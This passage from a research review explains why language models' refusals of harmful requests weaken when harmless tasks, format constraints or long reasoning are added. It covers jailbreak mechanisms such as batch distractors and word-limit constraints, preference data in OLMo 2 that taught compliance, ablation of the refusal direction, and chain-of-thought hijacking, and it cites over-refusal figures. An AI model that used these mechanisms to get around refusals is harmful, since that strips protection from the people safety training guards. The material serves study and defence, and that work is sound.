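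All five models tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The user's messages did not contradict the rules or try to trick the model, and the context was short. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, held up better than GPT-4o. Real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged 5.1 guardrails, so a shop's assistant may already have several rules to keep track of when the visitor arrives.

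Part of such a decline can be simple arithmetic. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of 20 rules only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time, even though it is no worse at following any single rule. To explain a jailbreak, adding harmless instructions would have to make the model less likely to refuse. The experiment does not show this, because the game's rules concerned what text to output.

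Load also does not easily explain why refusal should fail more than anything else. An overloaded assistant might skip the translation or overlook the question about the sign just as easily as it might fail to refuse. The few simple questions that were enough in Kim and colleagues' batch experiments should also hardly strain a leading model.

Extra demands can also make a model more likely to refuse. On the Chinese questions in *When Choices Become Risks*, attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded 65.7% of the time when it had to choose and explain. The rate fell to 20.3% when the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure, and to 12.7% when it asked for an explanation of the procedure and a better method. The content of the instructions mattered more than their number. The added demands concerned the harmful act itself, which may have made the danger more obvious.

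Mu and colleagues also tried to distract models from their system prompts with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role play. They report detailed results for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they fine-tuned to follow system prompts. Examples spread over earlier turns distracted this model more than the same number in a single message, and adding more examples increased the distraction only when they were spread out.

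Du and colleagues had found the reverse with harmful requests, where moving the harmless tasks to earlier turns removed most of the effect. The results probably differ because the system prompts in the newer test told the model to stay on its assigned task. Each earlier turn therefore showed an assistant ignoring its system prompt, and the model continued the pattern. The earlier turns in Du and colleagues' test contained only proper answers to ordinary tasks.

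### A formula for the pull of a pattern

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) describe this kind of pull mathematically in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*. Their distractor tasks are unintended tasks that a model infers from the prompt, such as continuing a familiar sequence. In September 2024, they asked GPT-4o for the numbers up to 30 without the multiples of 13. It left out 13 but included 26, as if it had gone back to ordinary counting.

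They treat the model's distribution over the next token, p_M, as a product of two others. One, p_C, takes the whole context into account, and the other, p_L, follows the local pattern:

p_M ∝ p_C^γ × p_L^(1−γ).

The weight γ is between 0 and 1, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Statisticians call this a product of experts.

Douglas and colleagues did not apply the formula to refusal, but the garden shop can illustrate how it would work. Suppose that the assistant has translated the sentence and listed the rivers, and has reached the question about the sign. To keep things simple, let it either refuse or answer. Taking the whole context into account, it would refuse with probability 0.95. Following only the pattern of answering one item after another, it would refuse with probability 0.02. With γ at 0.8, the two products are

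- refuse: 0.95^0.8 × 0.02^0.2 ≈ 0.439
- answer: 0.05^0.8 × 0.98^0.2 ≈ 0.091

and the probability of refusing is 0.439 / (0.439 + 0.091), or about 0.83. With γ at 0.6 it falls to 0.55, and at 0.4 to 0.24.

Multiplying the experts' probabilities lets one expert nearly rule out an outcome by giving it a very low probability. Suppose the local pattern gave refusing a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02. With γ at 0.6, the combined probability of refusing would fall from 0.55 to 0.27, while a weighted average would fall only from 0.58 to 0.57. If models do combine influences by multiplication, an instruction that makes refusal wording very unlikely could have a large effect even with a modest weight.

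The formula also suggests a correction. Douglas and colleagues rearranged it to recover p_C:

p_C ∝ p_M^(1+α) × p_L^(−α), with α = (1 − γ)/γ.

They estimated p_L by running the model again on the prompt without its task description, and tried a range of values for α. The correction improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task, and the median gain was 40 percentage points. One of the four tasks was a prompt injection. The models were older ones, including GPT-2 and Llama 2.

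These results support the formula as a description of how a local pattern can override an instruction. But it omits the most important part of an explanation of jailbreaks, a reason for γ to fall when the visitor adds another task. Because γ is also unknown in advance, the formula can fit almost any success rate after the fact.

### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts predict different results if an experimenter changes the prompt, the training or the model. The table shows what each account predicts on its simplest reading.

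| Change | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization | Instruction load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a refusal that breaks no harmless instruction | Refusal recovers | Little change | Little change |
| Leave the harmless tasks in the prompt but require no answer to them | Refusal recovers | Refusal stays weak | Refusal mostly recovers |
| Add refusals in the same format to the training data | Refusal recovers if training ranks it above obedience | Refusal recovers | Little change |
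| Use a larger model with the same kind of training | Little change | Refusal may get weaker | Refusal recovers |

When a prompt is a plain list of requests, the model can refuse the harmful one and answer the rest without disobeying any harmless instruction. Kim and colleagues' batches still weakened refusal in leading models. This is the best reason to prefer mismatched generalization over competing objectives as the explanation for lists of unrelated requests. Competing objectives is a more convincing explanation for rules about wording and format, because a refusal would break those rules.

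Du and colleagues put the tasks in earlier turns, so the model had already dealt with them when the harmful request arrived. This comes close to testing what happens when the tasks stay in place but don't require answers. Refusal mostly recovered, which is hard to explain by mismatched generalization if unusual text alone is supposed to weaken refusal. Mismatched generalization could still explain the result if safety training includes more conversations with several turns than messages with several tasks, but this again depends on data that outsiders cannot see.

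*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on model size from a related problem. In its test, DistractionIF, a model must carry out a user's instruction on a document, such as translating it. Each document contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, such as an editor's note about the output format. The model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three and keeps the right format.

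With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average DistractionIF score in the Qwen3 family fell from 65.97 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6 for the 235-billion-parameter model. The larger model should have done better if distraction came mainly from limited capacity. Its lower score suggests that the more capable model was readier to treat any text that looked like an instruction as one. But DistractionIF measures distraction by text in documents, not harmful compliance. A model could obey an editor's stray note and still refuse a dangerous request, so the result does not show that larger models are easier to jailbreak with distractors.

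Su and colleagues looked for a cause in the probabilities that the models gave to good and bad responses. They used perplexity, which for a response of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)),

so a lower value means that the model finds the response more natural. They divided the perplexity of responses that had fallen for the stray remarks by that of correct responses. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the larger model saw less difference between obeying the remarks and ignoring them.

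The largest Qwen3 model wrote the bad responses and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones, which complicates this reading. A large Qwen3 model may assign a higher probability to the bad responses because it writes in a similar way, and this would lower the ratio even if its resistance to stray remarks had not changed.

Reasoning before answering did not reliably help either. It lowered scores in Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use the whole network for every token, but raised them in three models that use only part of it for each token. Two of those three were also much larger, and Su and colleagues had no whole-network models of that size for comparison, so they could not tell whether size or design made the difference.

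## How preference data taught one model to comply when a formatting instruction was added

Outsiders can inspect the training data of OLMo 2, unlike that of most commercial models. The research institute Ai2 released this family of language models with its preference data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used these releases to study a model that answered some harmful requests only when the user added a harmless constraint, such as a word limit. They traced much of this behaviour to particular preference pairs and tested the link by retraining the model on altered data.

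### Refusal with and without a word limit

Xiao and Aranguri compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after DPO. They used 120 harmful requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real users' conversations with chat models. Each request came with a harmless constraint on the answer, typically in brackets. They sampled 100 responses to each request from both checkpoints, with and without the constraint. GPT-5-mini rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 100, and they counted scores above 50 as harmful.

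Before DPO, the model gave almost no harmful responses, whether or not the request included a formatting constraint. After DPO, it still refused nearly all of the bare requests, but 7.63% of its responses to requests with a constraint were harmful. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model, where that figure was about 25%.

Individual requests varied widely around the average. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study from Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, the model complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit, and never when it didn't. The earlier checkpoint never complied, with or without the limit.

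The 7.63% figure is less certain than it looks. A person who labelled 500 responses, half of which GPT-5-mini had judged harmful, agreed with it on 90.6% of them. But most responses in the test were judged harmless, so if GPT-5-mini missed harm in 3% of those, the true rate would be nearly three points higher. The reported 95% interval of ±0.36 points also seems too narrow. Even 12,000 independent responses would give about ±0.48 points, and these came from only 120 requests. All 120 had the very specific format in which, according to Goodfire, the researchers first noticed the behaviour, but they found a similar jump on a separate set of more natural prompts.

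### What a single pair teaches

The DPO stage used 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. If one model in the pool refuses a harmful request and another answers it in the requested style, a high grade for the answer is enough to teach the new model to comply.

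In one such pair, the prompt asks for an insult to a named person in mock-medieval English. The preferred response delivers the insult, and the rejected response is a one-sentence refusal. DPO minimises a loss that Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write in a form equivalent to

L = −average of log σ(βΔ), with

Δ = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)).

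Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected response, π the model in training and π₀ the model before DPO. The constant β sets how strongly each pair counts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one.

Suppose the model can give only the two responses in this pair, the insult with probability 0.02 and the refusal with probability 0.98, and let β be 0.1. Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the probability of the insult to 0.10, Δ becomes 1.69 and the loss falls to 0.612. If the labels were swapped, the same change would raise the loss to 0.781, so training would push the model towards refusing.

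The formula has no term for harm, so the labels alone determine which response training favors. Even if the model initially has a strong tendency to refuse, the starting pressure on Δ is the same for every pair, because Δ starts at 0 however unlikely the preferred response was.

### Tracing the behaviour to training pairs

The dataset is too large to read, so Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs using the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They assumed that many behaviours correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. If so, a pair that teaches a behaviour should point in roughly the same direction as the behaviour.

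To find clear examples of the behaviour, the researchers first had xAI's model Grok write 8,000 harmful requests, then added one to three constraints to each from a set of 12. They sampled responses to each request from both checkpoints, 100 with the constraints and 100 without. They kept only the requests for which harmful responses appeared after DPO and only with the constraints present, which left 150.

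For each of the 150, they took a harmful response r₁ from the later checkpoint and a harmless response r₀ from the earlier one. They ran both through the earlier checkpoint and computed

v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀),

where p is the prompt and ā is the average activation at layer 20 over the tokens of the response. The average of these 150 difference vectors is the probe. Every preference pair then got a vector of its own, the average activation for its preferred response minus that for its rejected response. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector d and the probe v,

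score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

To check the probe, the researchers added it to the earlier checkpoint's activations as the model responded. The rate of harmful responses to requests with a constraint rose from 0% to 29%, while the rate for bare requests barely changed.

The highest-scoring pairs were harmful requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire summarises the top five, which include requests for a poem mocking a public figure's looks and several crude or sexual comic stories. These are much milder than many requests in safety tests, and a reasonable person might prefer the poem to a refusal. The lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite labels, some of which look too strict. In one,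 the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The preference data was therefore inconsistent about when to refuse, and calling all of the high-scoring pairs mislabelled assumes that the model should refuse every one of those requests.

### Retraining on altered data

A high similarity score does not prove that a pair caused the model to comply. To test this, Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint after either removing the highest-ranked pairs or swapping their labels so that the refusal became the preferred response.

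The researchers compared the probe with three other ways of choosing pairs. The first was random choice. The second, LESS, estimates a pair's influence from how similarly the pair and examples of the behaviour would change the model's weights. The third used GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of both responses to rank pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to the 120 requests with a constraint, which was 7.63% with the original data.

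| Choice of pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe cut the rate by about 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Part of the drop does not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced the rate, to 4.96%, probably because it weakened the effect of DPO in general. Compared with choosing pairs at random, using the probe cut the rate by 57% for removal and 67% for swapping.

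The probe was clearly the best method only when the researchers changed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data. Removing the 3,000 pairs with the largest difference in toxicity, less than 1% of the data, more than halved the rate. The three random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so differences of about one percentage point between methods may mean little. The toxicity rating worked well without considering the formatting instruction, and adding a score for following instructions did not consistently improve the results.

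Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings. The probe's figure excludes building it, which involved rating about 3.2 million responses to Grok's requests and would cost roughly $2,000 at the same price per response as the toxicity ratings. LESS used the same 150 examples, so this cost would apply to it too. The toxicity ratings may well be the cheapest of the three for a single search, but the probe has the advantage if someone can reuse it.

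Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether the altered training made the model less useful. The table gives percentage scores for school mathematics problems (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval) and refusal of safe requests that look unsafe (XSTest). Lower is better only for XSTest.

| Training | Mathematics | Instruction following | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
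| DPO on the original data | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| 30,000 pairs removed with the probe | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 pairs swapped with the probe | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Leaving out DPO would have avoided the harmful behaviour but lost a large gain in mathematics. DPO also halved how often the model refused safe requests, and both interventions reversed part of that improvement. The data had taught the model to refuse less often in general, which helped with safe requests but also made it comply with more harmful ones. Swapping labels lowered the mathematics score by about four points, but so did swapping the same number at random, so the loss probably comes from reversing many labels, regardless of which ones.

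Finally, the researchers checked which of the 20 source models wrote the preferred responses in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair that contained a response from any of the four most over-represented models. The best result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. This variant picked out two InternLM models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B. Removing their data cut the harmful rate to 1.17% without hurting performance in mathematics, a reduction of 84% according to Goodfire's account and 85% according to the paper. When the researchers instead removed data from the four models picked out by the original probe, the rate was 2.33%.

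This intervention was much larger than the others, because the four models had written the preferred response in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri report no test that removes as many pairs at random. The four models were also not unusually bad sources. About 1.2% of GPT-4o's preferred responses were among the top 3,000 pairs, compared with 0.8% for the whole dataset.

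### Why tests of bare requests missed it

Standard safety tests usually send each harmful request by itself. On such a test, OLMo 2 would have looked almost equally safe before and after DPO. A word limit does not look like an attack, so a tester has little reason to add one. Ordinary users add them all the time. (Developers do too, but Xiao and Aranguri tested constraints only in the user's message.)

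The results do not show why the constraint was necessary. The model may have learned from the data to answer harmful requests that come with formatting instructions. Or DPO may have weakened refusal in general, with a visible effect only where refusal was already fragile. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer before DPO were −10 for a bare request and −5 for one with a word limit, which correspond to rates of about 0.005% and 0.7%. If DPO added 2.5 to both, the rates would rise to about 0.06% and 7.6%. A test of bare requests would barely detect the change, even though refusal had weakened equally in log-odds for both kinds of request.

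The toxicity rating ignored formatting, so its success favours this second explanation. Another of the study's experiments also supports it. That experiment grouped randomly chosen user prompts by how closely the change in the model's response matched the training pairs. One group contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards, and Goodfire notes that only some of them had an added constraint. A more direct test would remove only the pairs with formatting instructions, then only those without, and compare the results. If the second explanation is right, the preference data weakened refusal, but something else, such as competing objectives, made it fragile when a constraint was present.

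### The same problem in newer preference data

Ai2 later built a new preference dataset, Dolci, for its OLMo 3 models. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, including Aranguri, looked for unwanted lessons in its roughly 260,000 pairs before training on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

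These differences predicted how the model's responses would change after DPO. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. The analysis also found sets of pairs that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, many of these requests used a fictional setting to justify the harm, and the preferred response complied.

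Bhalla and colleagues found that two OLMo models and a Llama model trained on Dolci complied with more harmful requests after DPO, as did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3, an earlier Ai2 preference dataset. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, as OLMo 2 had. Sun, Conmy and Engels similarly found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in an OLMo 3 model became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

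Removing the responsible pairs can stop a model from learning to comply, but it can't teach refusal beyond what the remaining data supports. Bhalla and colleagues had more consistent success with reward shaping, which adds a term to the training signal that rewards or penalises a chosen concept. Rewarding refusal raised the refusal rate on harmful requests while keeping much of the improvement in general ability. They could adjust the term's weight to balance refusal against general ability.

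Ai2 (2026) says this tracing was possible because it released individual preference pairs, checkpoints and training recipes. Ai2 promotes open models and Goodfire is building the method into a product, so both have an interest in presenting the work favourably. The Dolci tests support the finding that preference data can weaken refusal. They do not replicate the effect of the word limit, because they used standard sets of harmful requests and did not measure the effect of adding a formatting instruction.

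### How far the case generalises

Xiao and Aranguri say the main limitation of their work is that they studied one harmful behaviour in one model family. They did apply their search for unknown behaviours to OLMo 3, where it identified harmful role-play requests. The rate of harmful responses to these requests rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after. But they chose the requests from a group in which the search had already indicated a change, so the figures do not describe role play in general.

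The Llama results show that the problem is not specific to OLMo's pretraining, but all of the preference data in these studies came from Ai2. Lu and colleagues also found that their small models refused less after DPO on a general-purpose dataset, but they did not trace the drop to particular preference pairs.

Finding and removing the training examples responsible for a behaviour may also work better for refusal than for most behaviours. Rosser and Lee trained a simplified version of OLMo 3 with supervised fine-tuning and tried to remove seven behaviours by filtering the data, including heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. In most cases, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing random ones, but refusal was the main exception. They suspect that most of the other behaviours were already present before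 fine-tuning as part of a general assistant persona, so no small set of examples had taught them.

Leading commercial models can also learn unintended cues from post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 could respond to a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as if the message were a riddle. The cue was the prompt's style, as a word limit was for OLMo 2, but the failure did not involve refusing harmful requests. The successful batch attacks on GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude-4.6-Sonnet might have a similar cause in preference data, or a different one. Testing this would require the companies' preference pairs and a checkpoint from before preference training.

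## What changes inside the model when instructions are added

Faulty preference pairs can explain why a model learned to comply when a word limit was present, but not what the word limit does while the model is processing a prompt. In open models, researchers can record the activations with and without an added instruction, and alter them to see whether the model refuses again.

Added instructions might weaken the signal that normally leads to a refusal. They might instead change the form that signal takes in the activations, or they might matter only because they make the context longer. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* is the most relevant paper for deciding between these explanations, because it tests whether a signal measured without added instructions still controls refusal when neutral instructions are present.

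### The refusal direction

A chat model processes text through a stack of layers (40 in Qwen3-14B), and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. As in the OLMo 2 study, a direction is a consistent difference between two groups of these lists.

To find a direction that goes with refusal, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token position, usually near the end of the prompt. The difference in means is

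r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts but keeps any consistent difference between the two groups, which could include an accidental one such as length.

Steering means changing the activations along such a direction while the model runs. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and h is an activation, researchers can add the direction or remove it (ablation):

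- addition: h′ = h + α r̂, where α sets the strength
- ablation: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

In two dimensions, for example, r̂ might be (0.6, 0.8) and h might be (5, 10). The projection r̂ · h, which measures how much of the direction h contains, is 11. Ablation turns h into (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is 0. Recording a projection shows only that it rises and falls with refusal. Because steering changes the model's computation, it can show that the direction has an effect. Xiao and Aranguri used steering this way when they made OLMo 2 comply with more constrained requests.

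According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction could control refusal. Ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests on Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. Ablating the direction raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered the model's answer rate on harmless requests from 94% to 1%. Control was less complete in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), where steering away from the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

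Later work has found that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that models tend to refuse, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53° to 66°). Yet adding any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, with the refusals differing mostly in wording.

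Ablation was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused about 30–50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. *Minionese* also cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that could each control refusal, so the refusal direction is only one of several that work.

Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting marker after it. In all three models they tested, activations at the request's last token grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the marker grouped mainly by whether the model refused. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the request's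 last token still resembled those for harmful requests it refused.

To test this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues took harmless requests and added to each a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction pushed it towards answering yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no.

They also found that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without removing the model's representation of harm. This could explain why Rowney and Ying saw models discuss the ethics of a request and then answer it. If distractors work the same way, the garden shop's assistant may answer the question about the sign while still representing it as harmful. But the analysis covered optimised strings of characters, persuasive rewordings and ready-made templates, not lists of harmless tasks.

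The formatting markers affect refusal. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues left out the markers after the user's message, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. This shows that a part of the prompt with no topic helps cause the refusal.

In models that reason before answering, refusal also depends partly on the written chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering the activations works less well when the existing chain of thought is kept than when the model writes a new one under steering. Changing only the activations can therefore understate how much a model's refusal has been weakened or restored.

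### A direction that fails when instructions are present

An instruction can also be represented as a vector. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) computes this vector as the difference between a model's activations on inputs with and without the instruction. Adding the vector to the model's activations can make it follow the instruction better.

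*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* examined one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in detail to see why neutral instructions reduce refusal. It used differences in means to find sets of directions related to refusal, harm and instructions. These sets held partly overlapping information about harm and instructions, so the model does not fully separate the two.

The steering results are more informative because they come from interventions, which test what these vectors can do in this model. A vector computed from prompts without instructions was not enough to restore refusal once neutral instructions were present, but some instruction-related vectors unrelated to refusal did restore it.

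If the signal had only become weaker, adding the first vector should have made the model refuse again. Suppose the model refuses when the projection on the relevant direction exceeds 10, and the visitor's harmless tasks lower it to 6. Adding 5 along that direction raises it to 11, so the model, acting as the shop's assistant, would refuse again.

Now suppose the tasks have also turned the relevant direction by an angle θ. A push of strength α along the old direction then raises the projection on the new one by only α cos θ. At 60°, a push of 5 adds 2.5, so the total is 8.5 and the assistant still answers. At 90°, a push of any strength along the old direction adds nothing. The study also found evidence that neutral instructions shift the geometry of refusal, which is consistent with this account.

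Joad and colleagues could make a model refuse with directions about 60° apart, as long as they steered strongly enough. If adding instructions turned the direction by that much, strong steering would probably still work, although their models were larger and their tests did not add neutral instructions to harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also found that the directions for refusing harmful requests were highly consistent across tasks, so a large turn whenever the task changes seems unlikely.

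Failure to transfer between settings is not unusual, though. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took refusal directions from base models and tested them on the same models' chat versions. The table shows the share of requests the chat model refused.

| Chat model and test | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, direction added, harmless requests | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
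| Gemma-2-9B, direction ablated, harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, direction added, harmless requests | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, direction ablated, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

On the small Qwen model, the base direction removed refusal almost as well as the chat model's own direction, but it was much worse at producing refusal. The same could be true of Qwen3-1.7B with neutral instructions. A vector that fails to restore refusal may still be part of what the model uses when it refuses.

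Another possibility is that the refusal signal keeps its strength and location, but later layers respond to it differently. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that instructions can have this kind of effect in OLMo 2. They recorded activations at the last token of an instruction, copied them into a run without the instruction, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking. Copying from two layers at once often raised the answer by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer alone.

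The effect of one part of the signal therefore depended on whether another was present. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that the early representation of an instruction selects which pathways the later layers use. If refusal works like this, the same refusal vector could determine whether the model refuses on one pathway and have almost no effect on another. An instruction-related vector could then restore refusal by changing the pathway, even if it contained no refusal signal. But they tested tasks such as giving the opposite of an adjective, so applying the result to refusal is a guess.

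A more mundane explanation is that steering the model strongly along an instruction-related vector disrupts the harmless tasks, leaving little in the prompt to respond to except the harmful request, which the model then refuses. To separate this explanation from the others, one can check whether random vectors of the same length also restore refusal and whether the steered model still completes the harmless tasks.

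### What a single format instruction does

The single-letter instruction in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* made Llama-3.1-8B much less likely to begin a refusal. The experimenters also measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction for the same hazardous questions in open and multiple-choice form. For questions the model usually refused in open form, the similarity at layer 11 was about 0.11–0.12 in open form and about 0.035–0.038 in multiple-choice form, which is close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

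This drop in similarity to the old direction could mean that the refusal signal has a third of its normal strength, or that the refusal part of the activation kept its full length but turned by about 70°. Measurements along a fixed direction cannot distinguish the two, which is why the steering test on Qwen3-1.7B is useful. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the answer options and had a different system prompt, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the format instruction. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in similarity was small and noisy.

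The experimenters then estimated the model's most likely output word at each layer. With an open question, the probability of starting with a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. With a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of starting with a refusal stayed near zero.

The order suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, the experimenters switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

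This is causal evidence that the heads affect the outcome, but they account for only a small part of the effect. Without the format instruction, the refusal opening had a probability of about 0.5, so switching off the heads recovered less than a tenth of what the instruction had removed. Also, because probabilities add up to 1, making the letters less likely raises the probability of other words, even if the heads don't affect the refusal signal. Refusal did not come back in Qwen3-8B.

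Length can't explain the effect of such a short instruction, but longer contexts may still weaken refusal in their own way.

### Refusal dilution in long reasoning

Zhao, Fu and colleagues propose a form of the weaker-signal account that they call refusal dilution, in which tokens that express harmful intent strengthen the refusal signal and harmless tokens weaken it. As a model works through a long harmless puzzle, the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what it attends to, so the signal can fall below the level needed for a refusal.

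In an initial test of behaviour, the open reasoning model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when its reasoning was cut to almost nothing, 51% with its usual reasoning and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. But the third condition also added an instruction, which may account for part of the increase from 51% to 80%.

To isolate the effect of reasoning length, one experiment gave Qwen3-14B the same puzzle before harmful and harmless requests and cut off its puzzle reasoning at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The experiment measured the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction at the final input token. In the later layers, this projection fell as the reasoning got longer, but only for harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

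The experimenters set the length of the puzzle reasoning, so they could show that adding more of it lowers the projection. The lower projection is only correlated with compliance. Because they measured along a fixed direction, the signal may also have moved to a different direction as well as weakened. Adding the original direction back after long reasoning would test this. If refusal returned, the signal had probably just weakened, and if it didn't, long reasoning would resemble neutral instructions.

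For attention, they compared the weight that each head gave to the harmful request with the weight it gave to the puzzle in the prompt:

attention ratio = (total weight on the request) / (total weight on the puzzle prompt).

The ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, mostly in layers 15 to 35. This is stronger evidence than a fall in the request's share alone, because the weights in a head add up to 1 and every extra token tends to leave less for the rest. That effect alone would reduce the weight on the request and the puzzle in the same proportion, leaving the ratio constant. The fall in the ratio means that attention also shifted from the request towards the puzzle, so "dilution" slightly understates the finding.

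The attention ratio and the refusal signal fell together. To test whether one caused the other, Zhao, Fu and colleagues switched off the heads whose ratio fell most consistently as length increased. This weakened the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than later ones.

Switching these heads off completely showed that they help produce the refusal signal. Long reasoning only redirects their attention, so the experiment does not show that long reasoning weakens refusal through them. A more direct test would hold the heads' attention to the harmful request steady as the reasoning grows, then check whether the model keeps refusing.

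More reasoning does not always help an attacker, either. With the jailbreak from the same paper, GPT-5-mini answered 72% of 50 harmful requests at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. These rates differ by only a few requests and show no upward trend, although the setting may not closely match how long the model reasons.

### Long harmless text without extra tasks

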